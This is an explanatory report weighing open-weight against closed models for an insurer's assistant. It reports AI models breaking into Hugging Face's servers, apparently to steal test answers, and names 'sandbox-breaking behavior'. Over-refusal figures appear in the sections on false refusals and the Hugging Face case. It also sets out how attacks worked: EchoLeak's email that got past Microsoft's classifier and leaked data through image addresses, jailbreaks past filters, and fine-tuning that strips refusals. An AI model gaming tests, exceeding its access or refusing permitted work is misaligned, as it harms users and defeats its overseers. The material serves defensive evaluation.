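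These rates look small until an attacker tries repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 140 for an even chance of success against Opus 4.5, 14 against Kimi K2 and 8 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures probably exaggerate the danger, because attempts are not really independent. In a different Gray Swan test, which used very strong attacks, single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. At that rate, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, but the actual figure was 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In some scenarios, the model apparently resists the attacks however often the attacker tries.

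After the competition, the team replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and on two that had not taken part, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 with its reasoning mode off. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Weights | Success rate of replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 16% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning on | Open | 30% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning off | Open | 35% |
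| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 45% |
| Nova 1 Premier | Closed | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models that took part, since the replayed set includes attacks that participants devised against them. Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 with reasoning off did not take part, so none of the attacks were devised against them.

An attacker doesn't need to know which model the insurer uses. The 44 replayed attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that some attacks exploit common weaknesses in how models follow instructions. One template, written to make the model act as if it were inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with minor changes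 in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

### Figures in system cards

Developers publish some injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card of September 2026 includes a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 fixed attacks in 37 scenarios. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15 attempts. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 was also tested, so its rate was at least 9.2%. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, in November, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

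Gray Swan keeps changing this benchmark, so figures from different editions are hard to compare. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Claude Opus 5 an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker adapts. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learns by trial and error which attacks succeed. In 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, its latest version succeeded at least once in 38 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in all 40 against Opus 5. Shade had practised on these same scenarios, an advantage that few real attackers would have. Seven months earlier, VentureBeat had reported a 0% success rate against the older Opus 4.6 in a coding test that also allowed 200 attempts, but a rate of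 zero evidently shows only that one particular attacker failed.

All of Shade's successful attacks in the Fable 5.1 test were against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A filter meant to prevent misuse for hacking had diverted about 64% of the requests to that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The safeguard against misuse made the agent easier to hijack, so the two meanings of safety conflict here too. The diversion also means that a company renting a closed model may depend on a second model it never chose.

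### Whether any open-weight model matches the leaders

Open-weight models compare most favourably with closed models on LivePI, an injection benchmark with results from May 2026. The table shows overall rates from Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026), rates for attacks hidden in documents from Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Local Docs (n=50)* (2026), and rates for attacks hidden in emails from Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)* (2026). Lower rates are better.

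| Model | Weights | Overall | Documents | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 10.7% | 0% | 2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 16.6% | 12% | 6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Closed | 27.2% | 34% | 20% |
| GLM-5 | Open | 27.8% | 50% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 29.6% | 30% | 12% |

Kimi K2.5 came second, well ahead of recent closed models from OpenAI and Google. Wizwand only compiles other people's results, and the document and email tests have 50 cases each, so Kimi's 12% has a margin of error of about 9 points. But the gap between Kimi and GPT-5.3-Codex on documents is too large to be explained by chance. The insurer would care most about the document column. GLM-5 failed half the time there despite doing as well as Kimi on email, a difference that an overall rate would have hidden.

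None of CAISI's public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, so the closed leaders could at best equal it. Anthropic's best model did better than every open-weight model in the 2026 competition, on LivePI and in the benchmark in Anthropic's system card. But several open-weight models beat closed models from other large developers, and a closed model had the worst result in the 2026 competition. As with jailbreaks, who developed a model predicts its result better than whether its weights are open. Judging by GLM-5.2's results, open-weight models have also improved quickly. However, none has yet been shown to resist a determined, adapting attacker as well as the closed leaders can, and even those leaders don't do so reliably.

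### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a closed product that searches a company's emails and files to answer employees' questions. It had several defences against prompt injection, but in January 2025 the security firm Aim Labs reported a flaw to Microsoft that let an attack get past them. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack as "zero-click", meaning that the victim didn't have to open or click anything.

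The attacker sent an employee one email, worded as though it were addressed to a person. This wording got it past Microsoft's classifier for detecting injections, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary business question, Copilot searched for relevant material and found the email. It then followed the email's instructions to gather private data and put it into the address of a link or an image on the attacker's server. Loading an image sends its full address to the server that holds it, so the data could leave without a click. The attack also bypassed a Microsoft defence that removed suspicious links.

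Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report. It told customers that they didn't need to do anything and that nobody had used the flaw in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. A similar flaw that required a click appeared in 2026. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes an attack in which the instruction is inside the address of a link to Copilot, and the data again leaves in an outgoing request. Microsoft fixed this flaw on its servers too.

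The damage depended on how Microsoft had built the application, although a more resistant model might have ignored the email. The application let text from any outsider into the same conversation as confidential files, and let the output contact outside servers. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. An insurer that built the same application on a self-hosted open-weight model would have the same vulnerability, and would have to find and fix it without Microsoft's help.

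### Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

One remedy is to remove at least one part of the trifecta. The insurer's assistant has to read documents from strangers, so the insurer must restrict what data the assistant can reach and how it can send information out. The policy lookup can return only the records of the logged-in customer. The refund tool can pay only the account already on file, up to a fixed limit. The chat window can refuse to load images or links from outside addresses. The insurer's ordinary software enforces these rules, so they hold with any model, even one that is following injected instructions.

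Narrow permissions reduce how much the insurer can automate, since staff have to handle whatever falls outside them. The insurer can estimate this extra work by counting how many past refunds exceeded the proposed limit or went to a new account.

Human approval suits actions that are rare and costly, such as a large refund. An approver who has to confirm every small refund will probably stop reading the requests. Approval works only if the approver sees the actual tool call, with the amount, the account and the document that prompted it. The model's summary is not enough, because attackers in the 2026 competition regularly got agents to misbehave and then write a harmless-looking reply. Dziemian and colleagues also doubt that people can spot an attack by reading an agent's full record of actions, which is usually too long and complicated.

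Anthropic automates some of this checking in its own products. One safeguard inspects incoming material for injections, and another blocks dangerous tool calls before they run. With both on, the success rate of attacks on Fable 5.1 in 110 web-browsing scenarios fell from 2.64% of attempts to zero, though the attacks were written for an older model and did not adapt. A company that hosts its own model can put similar checks between the model and its tools.

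CaMeL is a more thorough design, in which text from strangers cannot choose actions. One model sees only the trusted request and writes a short program, for instance to read the invoice, extract the total, compare it with the policy and pay the account on file. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns only the values the program needs. Ordinary software then runs the program and checks where each value came from before passing it to a tool. The hidden line in the garage's invoice can't add a refund, because the program was complete before either model read the invoice. It could supply a false total, as any forged invoice could, so the insurer would still need its usual fraud checks.

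The drawback of this design is that the first model has to plan without seeing what the tools will return. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, found that agents completed a reasonable share of tasks only after the researchers added a full description of each tool's output. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job, which seems right for a policy database with fixed fields. The design works less well when the next step depends on what a document contains, as in a complicated claim.

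Other defences have measured costs on *AgentDojo* (2024), a test bed with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security cases. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the share of tasks that GPT-4o, an older closed model, completed while under attack:

| Defence | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 60.87% |
| Detector that screens for injections | 32.02% |
| Marking outside text as untrusted | 66.23% |
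| Repeating the user's request | 69.91% |

The detector cut the number of completed tasks by almost half, and in the banking tasks the share completed fell from 78.24% to 34.49%. That would be a very serious loss for a customer-service assistant. Repeating the request and marking outside text helped the agent finish its work, presumably because it was distracted less often. But both defences rely on the model to disregard the attack, so they give no guarantee against an attacker who adapts. The figures also understate what a perfect defence could achieve, because in some tasks the injected text overwrites information the agent needs, such as the details of a bill.

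### How much the choice of model decides

The insurer's expected loss from injected refunds is roughly

number of attempts × success rate × loss per success

The choice of model greatly affects the second term, with a 17-fold gap between the best and worst models in the 2026 competition. Permissions affect the third. Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 doctored invoices and the competition's rates apply. With Opus 4.5, about five would succeed, and if each took £5,000, the insurer would lose £25,000. With Kimi K2 and a £50 limit on refunds, about 48 would succeed, but the insurer would lose £2,400, less than a tenth as much, despite using the weaker model.

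These are averages, and a real attack could turn out very differently. If all 1,000 invoices carried the same hidden line, most of the attacks might fail or most might succeed, since an attack that has worked once on a model often works again. If most succeeded, the limit on each refund alone would not contain the losses. The insurer would also need a cap on total refunds per day, or an alarm when many refunds go to the same account.

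Leaked data is harder to limit in this way, because sending even one medical report to a stranger is a serious breach that cannot be undone. An assistant that can reach only the current customer's records has little to leak, even if an attacker hijacks the model. The attack success rate matters much more when the assistant needs access to many people's files, as a fraud investigator's might, and on present evidence a few closed models resist these attacks better than any open-weight one.

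## Filters run by the provider and filters run by the deployer

Filters act on text before the model receives it or before the customer sees the reply, while a refund limit takes effect after the model has decided what to do. Tests of a model alone leave out these filters, so they can overstate how often a jailbreak would work on a finished application.

### A burnt shed and a closed model

Suppose a customer tells the insurer's assistant that someone threw a petrol bomb at their shed, and asks whether the policy covers the damage. If the insurer rents a closed model, the message typically goes through several checks that the insurer did not build and cannot inspect.

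1. The insurer's software sends the provider the system prompt, the conversation and the relevant parts of the policy. An input filter, usually a smaller AI model called a classifier, estimates how likely it is that someone is asking for something dangerous.
2. If the estimate is below the provider's threshold, the message goes to the main model, which may still refuse.
3. An output filter checks the reply, for example for usable instructions on making a weapon. This can catch an attack that looked innocent on the way in.
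4. Afterwards, the provider's monitoring looks for misuse, including patterns that appear only across many requests.
5. If the provider's staff conclude that someone is using an account for attacks, they can suspend it.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the filters Anthropic runs on Fable 5, a closed model released in June 2026. These classifiers cover requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier detects such a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user receives a notice.

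*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess its own conversations for the monitoring step. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation.

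On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These detection rates are measured against another AI system, so they leave out misuse that both systems overlooked. But Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

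Suspending an account is an imprecise way to stop abuse when the account belongs to a business. An insurer's account, for example, may carry messages from thousands of policyholders. Unless the insurer attaches an identifier to each user, the provider can't block one abuser without blocking everyone.

These checks mostly target rare and very serious harms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says such measures aim to reduce high-severity harms, especially to national security and public safety. Providers' usage policies also forbid more ordinary abuse, but an insurer's most likely problems are errors rather than abuse. If the assistant tells a customer that the policy covers arson when it doesn't, the reply will probably pass every check because nothing in it is dangerous. The same goes for a refund to the wrong person or a reply containing another customer's address. Catching these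 errors means comparing the model's output with the insurer's own records, which is the insurer's job whichever model it uses.

### How well a provider's filters hold

Fable 5's safeguards stopped every offensive hacking task in tests where the attacker didn't try to evade them, according to SC Media. Anthropic then used an automated attacker that could continue for 400 turns and return to an earlier point whenever a safeguard stopped it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple and unlike real cyberattacks. The two models also differ in more than their filters, so the 51-point gap does not measure the effect of filters alone.

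Human attackers have had less success than the automated one, though they were attempting something harder. In a bug bounty, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that in effect switches off all of a model's safeguards, and found none. Anthropic acknowledges, however, that the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also from Anthropic, describes a filter that combines separate classifiers with a "linear probe", a simple formula applied to the main model's internal values while it runs. The filter uses one-fortieth as much computation as an earlier one. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. An attack that got full answers to only seven would count as a failure.

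Filters like this need access to the model's internal values. A company that hosts an open-weight model has that access and could build its own probe, while a customer renting a closed model could not. But few insurers employ anyone who could build one.

Strengthening a filter can interfere with legitimate use, as Anthropic found after researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. Their method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

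Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones. It calls this a safety margin, and it made Fable 5's much larger than any earlier model's. Anthropic says Amazon's method only got requests within this margin past the classifiers. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Closing the gap therefore meant more interruptions for ordinary programmers, even though, by Anthropic's account, the gap had given attackers nothing new.

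### The same claim on the insurer's own servers

If the insurer hosts an open-weight model itself, the message about the shed goes straight to the model unless the insurer puts something in between. Several developers publish filter models for this purpose, and anyone can download them:

- Llama Guard, from Meta, labels a message or a reply as safe or unsafe and names the category of harm, such as violent crime or a breach of privacy.
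- Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, adds a middle label, "controversial", which the deployer can treat as safe or unsafe. One version checks a reply while the main model is still writing it.
- gpt-oss-safeguard, from OpenAI, takes a policy that the deployer has written and works through whether the text complies with it.

The insurer might run Llama Guard on the customer's message, let the main model answer, and then have gpt-oss-safeguard check the reply against the insurer's own content policy. That policy could forbid any promise of cover that doesn't cite a clause, which a provider's weapons filter would not check for. However, the filter can only check that the reply cites a clause. Checking whether the clause covers arson requires the insurance policy itself.

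The insurer must also do its own monitoring, which means storing the flagged conversations, paying someone to read them, and deciding when to block a customer. It has one advantage over a provider, because it knows who its customers are and what they have claimed before. But a small company may install the filter and never read the alerts.

An insurer that rents a closed model can also use all three filters on top of the provider's, but it can't remove the provider's filters or change their thresholds. An insurer that hosts its own model controls every setting but starts without a provider's filters.

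Few published studies measure how such a system performs as a whole. *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment* (Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tests one that answers questions using World Bank documents, built by the United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC). It runs on Apertus, an open-weight Swiss model whose developers leave it to deployers to guard against jailbreaks. UNICC added classifiers to block harmful requests. The researchers also put GPT-5 into the same document-search system and tested both versions with three public sets of harmful requests. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

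| Test | Apertus system | GPT-5 system |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, official judge | 2.19% | 0% |
| HarmBench, second judge | 12.81% | 0.31% |
| JailbreakBench | 0% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT | 5.43% | 1.92% |

Apertus alone complied with 31.9% of HarmBench's direct requests. With the added safeguards, the rate fell to 2.19% according to the official judge, but that judge could not process 47.5% of the system's answers because they were too long. The 2.19% is seven successful attacks out of all 320 requests, so it evidently counts the unprocessed answers as safe. Among the answers the judge could process, the rate was about 4%. The second judge, which processed every answer, found 41 successful attacks, or 12.81%.

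Even that higher figure suggests a large improvement over the model on its own, though the two judges may apply different standards. The classifiers may not account for all of the improvement, because the model was also given World Bank documents, which may have distracted it from the harmful request. The requests were also fixed and public, so the results don't show how well the system would withstand an attacker who adapts.

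UNICC's safeguards brought the open-weight Apertus system fairly close to the GPT-5 system on harmful requests, but it did much worse on problems closer to the insurer's. It declined questions its documents didn't cover 49 to 51 percentage points less often than the GPT-5 system. Its answers to legitimate questions were factually correct 15 to 27 points less often, largely because it attributed facts to the wrong source. An insurer's assistant that made this mistake could quote an exclusion from someone else's policy.

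### When the model and the filter miss the same attacks

Suppose a model gives way to 25 of 100 attacks, and the deployer adds a filter that stops 80% of attacks. If the filter works equally well on all of them, it stops 20 of those 25 and 5 get through. The calculation is

attacks × model's failure rate × (1 − filter's success rate on the attacks that beat the model)

or 100 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.80) = 5.

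Filter vendors usually report the share of all attacks that a filter stops, but the final result depends only on how many it stops of the attacks that the model wouldn't have refused anyway. If 25 of 100 attacks beat the model, a filter could stop 70 of the other 75 but only 10 of those 25. Its overall rate would be 80%, but it would stop only 40% of the attacks that beat the model, so 15 would get through instead of the 5 that the overall rate suggests.

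A harmful request can get past both the model and the filter when they share weaknesses. Developers often build filters from language models, sometimes from the same family as the model they protect, and train them on similar examples of harmful requests. Both may therefore fail to catch a request disguised in an unfamiliar way. The filter is also usually smaller, so it may miss a coded request that the main model can decode and answer. If both are open, an attacker can also search in private for a message that gets past them.

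A deployer can measure how many attacks get past both the model and the filter. It first runs a set of attacks with the filter off, then reruns the successful ones with the filter on. A filter from a different developer may share fewer weaknesses with the model, but the deployer can only confirm this with this kind of test.

Filters also block legitimate requests. If the insurer's assistant receives 100,000 legitimate requests a day and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, 1,000 requests go unanswered. If the 100 attacks arrive on the same day and the filter stops 80 of them, about 93% of the requests it blocks are legitimate. The model would have refused most of the attacks by itself, so the filter prevents either 20 successful attacks or 10, depending on how many of the 80 the model would also have refused.

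Whether the filtering is worthwhile depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. Preventing twenty bomb recipes might justify annoying 1,000 customers, but preventing twenty rude poems about the insurer probably would not. The insurer could also send blocked messages to its staff instead of rejecting them, although handling 1,000 extra enquiries a day would require a sizeable team.

### Measured rates of false refusal

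The filter in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused 0.05% of real traffic, which would be 50 of the insurer's 100,000 requests. Fable 5's broader safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions at launch. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's users usually got an answer from the weaker model instead of a refusal. Both figures also include requests that the filters were right to block.

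Anthropic has since loosened some of these safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic expected fewer false positives from Fable 5.1 than from Fable 5 at launch, but more than from Opus 5. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before, which would mean that many of the earlier blocks did not protect anyone.

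False refusals affect some customers more than others, which an average rate doesn't show. Most of an insurer's customers will never mention anything resembling a cyberattack, but a business claiming on a cyber insurance policy may well paste in a ransom note or malicious code.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate requests from cybersecurity defenders. The 2,390 requests came from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting answers that were too vague to use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The models refused most often on the tasks where defenders most needed help, rejecting 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of requests about analysing malicious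 software.

These models are from 2024, and the rates may be quite different today. But Llama's refusals show that hosting an open-weight model removes only the provider's filters. The model's trained refusals come with the weights, although the deployer can alter them.

The models refused more often when a request said the work was authorised, rejecting 21.8% of these requests and 11.6% of the others. People may be more likely to include such a statement when a request is sensitive, which could explain some of the gap. But when the researchers removed the statement from the same requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the statement seems to cause most of the gap.

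Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to associate claims of authority with jailbreaks because attackers often make such claims. Nothing in a message can prove that its sender is a defender, so a provider that wants to treat defenders differently has to check who they are another way.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of how well they could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the classifiers that normally prevent such work to measure the models' full abilities. The models apparently broke in to steal the test answers. OpenAI later attributed the break-in mainly to an unreleased research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved.

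The models got into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They gained administrator control of one group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the test, according to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026).

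Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, detected the intrusion. Staff then had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the attacker had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first sent the log to commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

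Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that these were Claude Opus and Fable, which Hugging Face named only in its later timeline. Fable 5 had returned to service on 1 July with the new classifier that flagged more harmless requests, so Hugging Face may have encountered Anthropic's filters when they were near their strictest.

Staff switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. With the model's help, they reconstructed the order of about 17,600 actions, identified which credentials the attacker had touched, separated real damage from decoys, and deciphered most of the code the attacker had encrypted. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

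When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it still didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day and made the matter public on 21 July.

OpenAI concluded that the system-level guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the models' behaviour as unsafe, but they were not in place during the test. The safeguards on the commercial models were working, and they blocked Hugging Face, the victim of the incident. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident.

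### The "safety penalty" and trusted access

Bianco (2026), of Cisco's threat research group Talos, goes further in *The safety penalty*, recommending that security teams track how often their models refuse and either keep a fallback ready or use a model that won't refuse at all. The penalty is the time security staff lose when safeguards meant for the general public block their work. Attackers avoid it because they can choose an open-weight model that doesn't refuse, or strip the safety training out of one that does. Bianco argues that the penalty used to be worth accepting in exchange for much better models, but that the newest closed models have tighter safeguards and open-weight models have mostly caught up in reasoning.

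Measuring refusals is sound advice, and the Hugging Face case supports having a fallback, but it is weaker evidence that refusals give attackers a decisive advantage. Bianco writes that changing models delayed Hugging Face's response, but Hugging Face gave no figure for any delay in its disclosure and emphasised how quickly the analysis went. Hugging Face also had unusual expertise in running open models, as Bianco points out, so another company might have lost much more time.

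Bianco limits the argument to security teams and accepts that the same safeguards make sense in a normal business setting. The insurer's customer assistant is such a setting. A model that never refuses would help staff investigate a break-in, but it would be a poor choice for a public website unless the insurer added its own strong filters.

Providers have responded with trusted access, which means they verify an organisation's identity before giving it a model with fewer restrictions. They therefore don't have to rely on claims of authorisation made in a message, which prove nothing. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme after the incident and invited other defenders to apply. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. At launch it was available only to a small group of security organisations and infrastructure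 providers, and Anthropic planned to widen access gradually.

Hugging Face might have avoided the refusals if it had joined one of these programmes beforehand. By the time OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face had already begun its analysis with open models. The security company PromptArmor doubts that trusted access fully solves the problem, because such access often covers only some of a provider's models. The provider also decides who qualifies, and an ordinary insurer may be a much lower priority than a power company or a security firm.

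The insurer can use an open-weight fallback without anyone's approval, provided it has suitable hardware and someone who has practised using the model. It can keep this fallback for its security staff and still rent a closed model, with the provider's filters, for the assistant its customers use.

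## Fine-tuning: what a company gains and what it can break

Filters leave the model itself alone. Fine-tuning changes the model, and the change can reach its refusals even when nobody intends it to.

If the insurer has kept thousands of past enquiries and the replies its best staff wrote, fine-tuning on them could teach the assistant the house style and the trade's vocabulary. A 2025 OpenAI report, quoted by Sawers (2026), says that tuned models understand an industry's "terminology, style, and context" better than an ordinary GPT model does. Fine-tuning is a poor way to teach the current policy terms, which the assistant should look up because they may change at the next renewal.

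### How the training works

The training software shows the model a customer's message and calculates how likely the model was to write the reply that the staff member actually wrote. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make that reply more likely, and moves on to the next examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. A cheaper method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Where the model had a grid of weights W, it now uses

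W + (α / r) × B × A

B and A are long, thin grids whose short side has length r, and α sets how strongly the add-on counts. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With r at 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The insurer can store the add-on as a separate file and go back to the original model by leaving it out.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

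*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) reported that training on ordinary, harmless data could weaken a model's refusals, though less than harmful data did. The researchers tested Meta's Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune.

The most thorough measurement on newer models comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 tuned versions of eight open-weight models, using five harmless collections of training data. Three of these contained general or coding instructions, and the other two contained school maths problems and medical exam questions. They trained each version on just 1,600 examples, then sent it 288 plainly harmful requests and counted how many it complied with. The table gives the results for four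 of the models after LoRA training.

| Model | Before tuning | After general or coding instructions | After maths or medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |

These are large changes for so little training. Full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA, raising the rate for Llama to between 53.5% and 84.4%. The largest Qwen model was damaged less than the smallest, but one family is weak evidence, and the team tested no model above 32 billion parameters.

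The maths and medical data usually did no harm. The one exception was a model called OLMo-2-13B, whose rate rose by 23 to 35 points after training on the maths problems. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in Llama 3.1 8B after LoRA training on the same collection of maths problems that left that model's refusals intact in Cao's experiment. The training settings or the safety tests presumably differed. A company therefore can't assume that its data is safe just because it covers a narrow subject. An insurer's old correspondence, with its varied questions and helpful answers, probably looks more like the general instructions anyway.

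Chance also affects the results. When Cao and colleagues repeated training runs with the same model and data but a different random starting point, the rate typically varied by 5 points, and in one case by 26.

### Why the refusals weaken

A tuned model that answers harmful requests may no longer distinguish them from harmless ones, or it may distinguish them and answer anyway. To find out which, the team trained linear probes, simple formulas that read a model's internal values, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied them unchanged to the tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including those that complied with most harmful requests. Just before the answer began, however, the internal values for harmful requests had shifted towards the side the probes classify as harmless. In the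 versions with weakened refusals, the probes typically missed 39% of harmful requests at that point.

The distinction survives, but it has less effect on what the model does next. A probe can detect that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. The effect may be weaker because almost every example in an ordinary training set has a helpful answer that starts immediately.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found a way to make the damage much worse without any harmful data. They inserted alarming keywords into harmless instructions so that Llama 3.1 8B refused most of them, then trained it to give the normal, helpful answers. With four keywords scattered through each instruction, the tuned model failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests, compared with 5% when the same words were in a block at the end. Apparently, the model could learn to ignore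 words at the end, while scattered words forced a more general change. The team ran each condition only once, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance.

This applies to the burnt shed example. To reduce false refusals, an insurer might collect claims about arson, assault and poisoning that the model refused to answer, and train it to answer them. Those words would be scattered through the messages, as they are in real life. Training on real claims would probably do less damage than training on examples built for the purpose, but it would push the model in the same direction.

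The usual remedy is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the fine-tuning data. Cao's results give some reason for optimism, since the model can still recognise a harmful request and only needs to relearn what to do with it. How much of the refusal behaviour this restores will depend on the model and the data, so the insurer has to try several proportions and measure each. Too many refusals would bring back the problem with the shed.

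Another approach is to remove the training examples that do the damage, as *DataShield* (2026) aims to do. RefusalGuard instead restricts how training can change the model, and it preserved refusals much better than ordinary LoRA. But it can reduce accuracy. In a test with harmful training data, Qwen2.5-7B solved 63.5% of maths problems with RefusalGuard and 72.5% with ordinary LoRA.

### The Waterloo and FAR.AI study

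In August 2026 the University of Waterloo announced that a team it led with the non-profit FAR.AI had tested 21 open-weight models and defeated the safeguards of every one (*Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*). The team's paper is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026).

The team attacked each model in nine ways, most of which involved further training, and tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. It kept the most harmful version that had lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model reached at least 0.74 on the harmfulness scale.

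None of the 21 models had more than 8 billion parameters, and five were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering, so "leading" overstates their standing. But the team also ran a smaller set of attacks on two larger models. With 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, so being larger doesn't seem to protect a model.

The team also applied seven of the available defences to three models, and none of the defences withstood the full set of attacks. Two of them severely damaged the Llama models' general knowledge and still left the models easy to corrupt. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a tampering attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even against a model that resists thousands of training steps.

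This finding is serious for public policy because a developer who publishes weights cannot count on the safeguards staying in place. It is much less relevant to the insurer's assistant, because someone who tampers with their own copy does not change the insurer's. To harm the assistant directly, someone would have to alter the insurer's copy, or the file before the insurer downloaded it.

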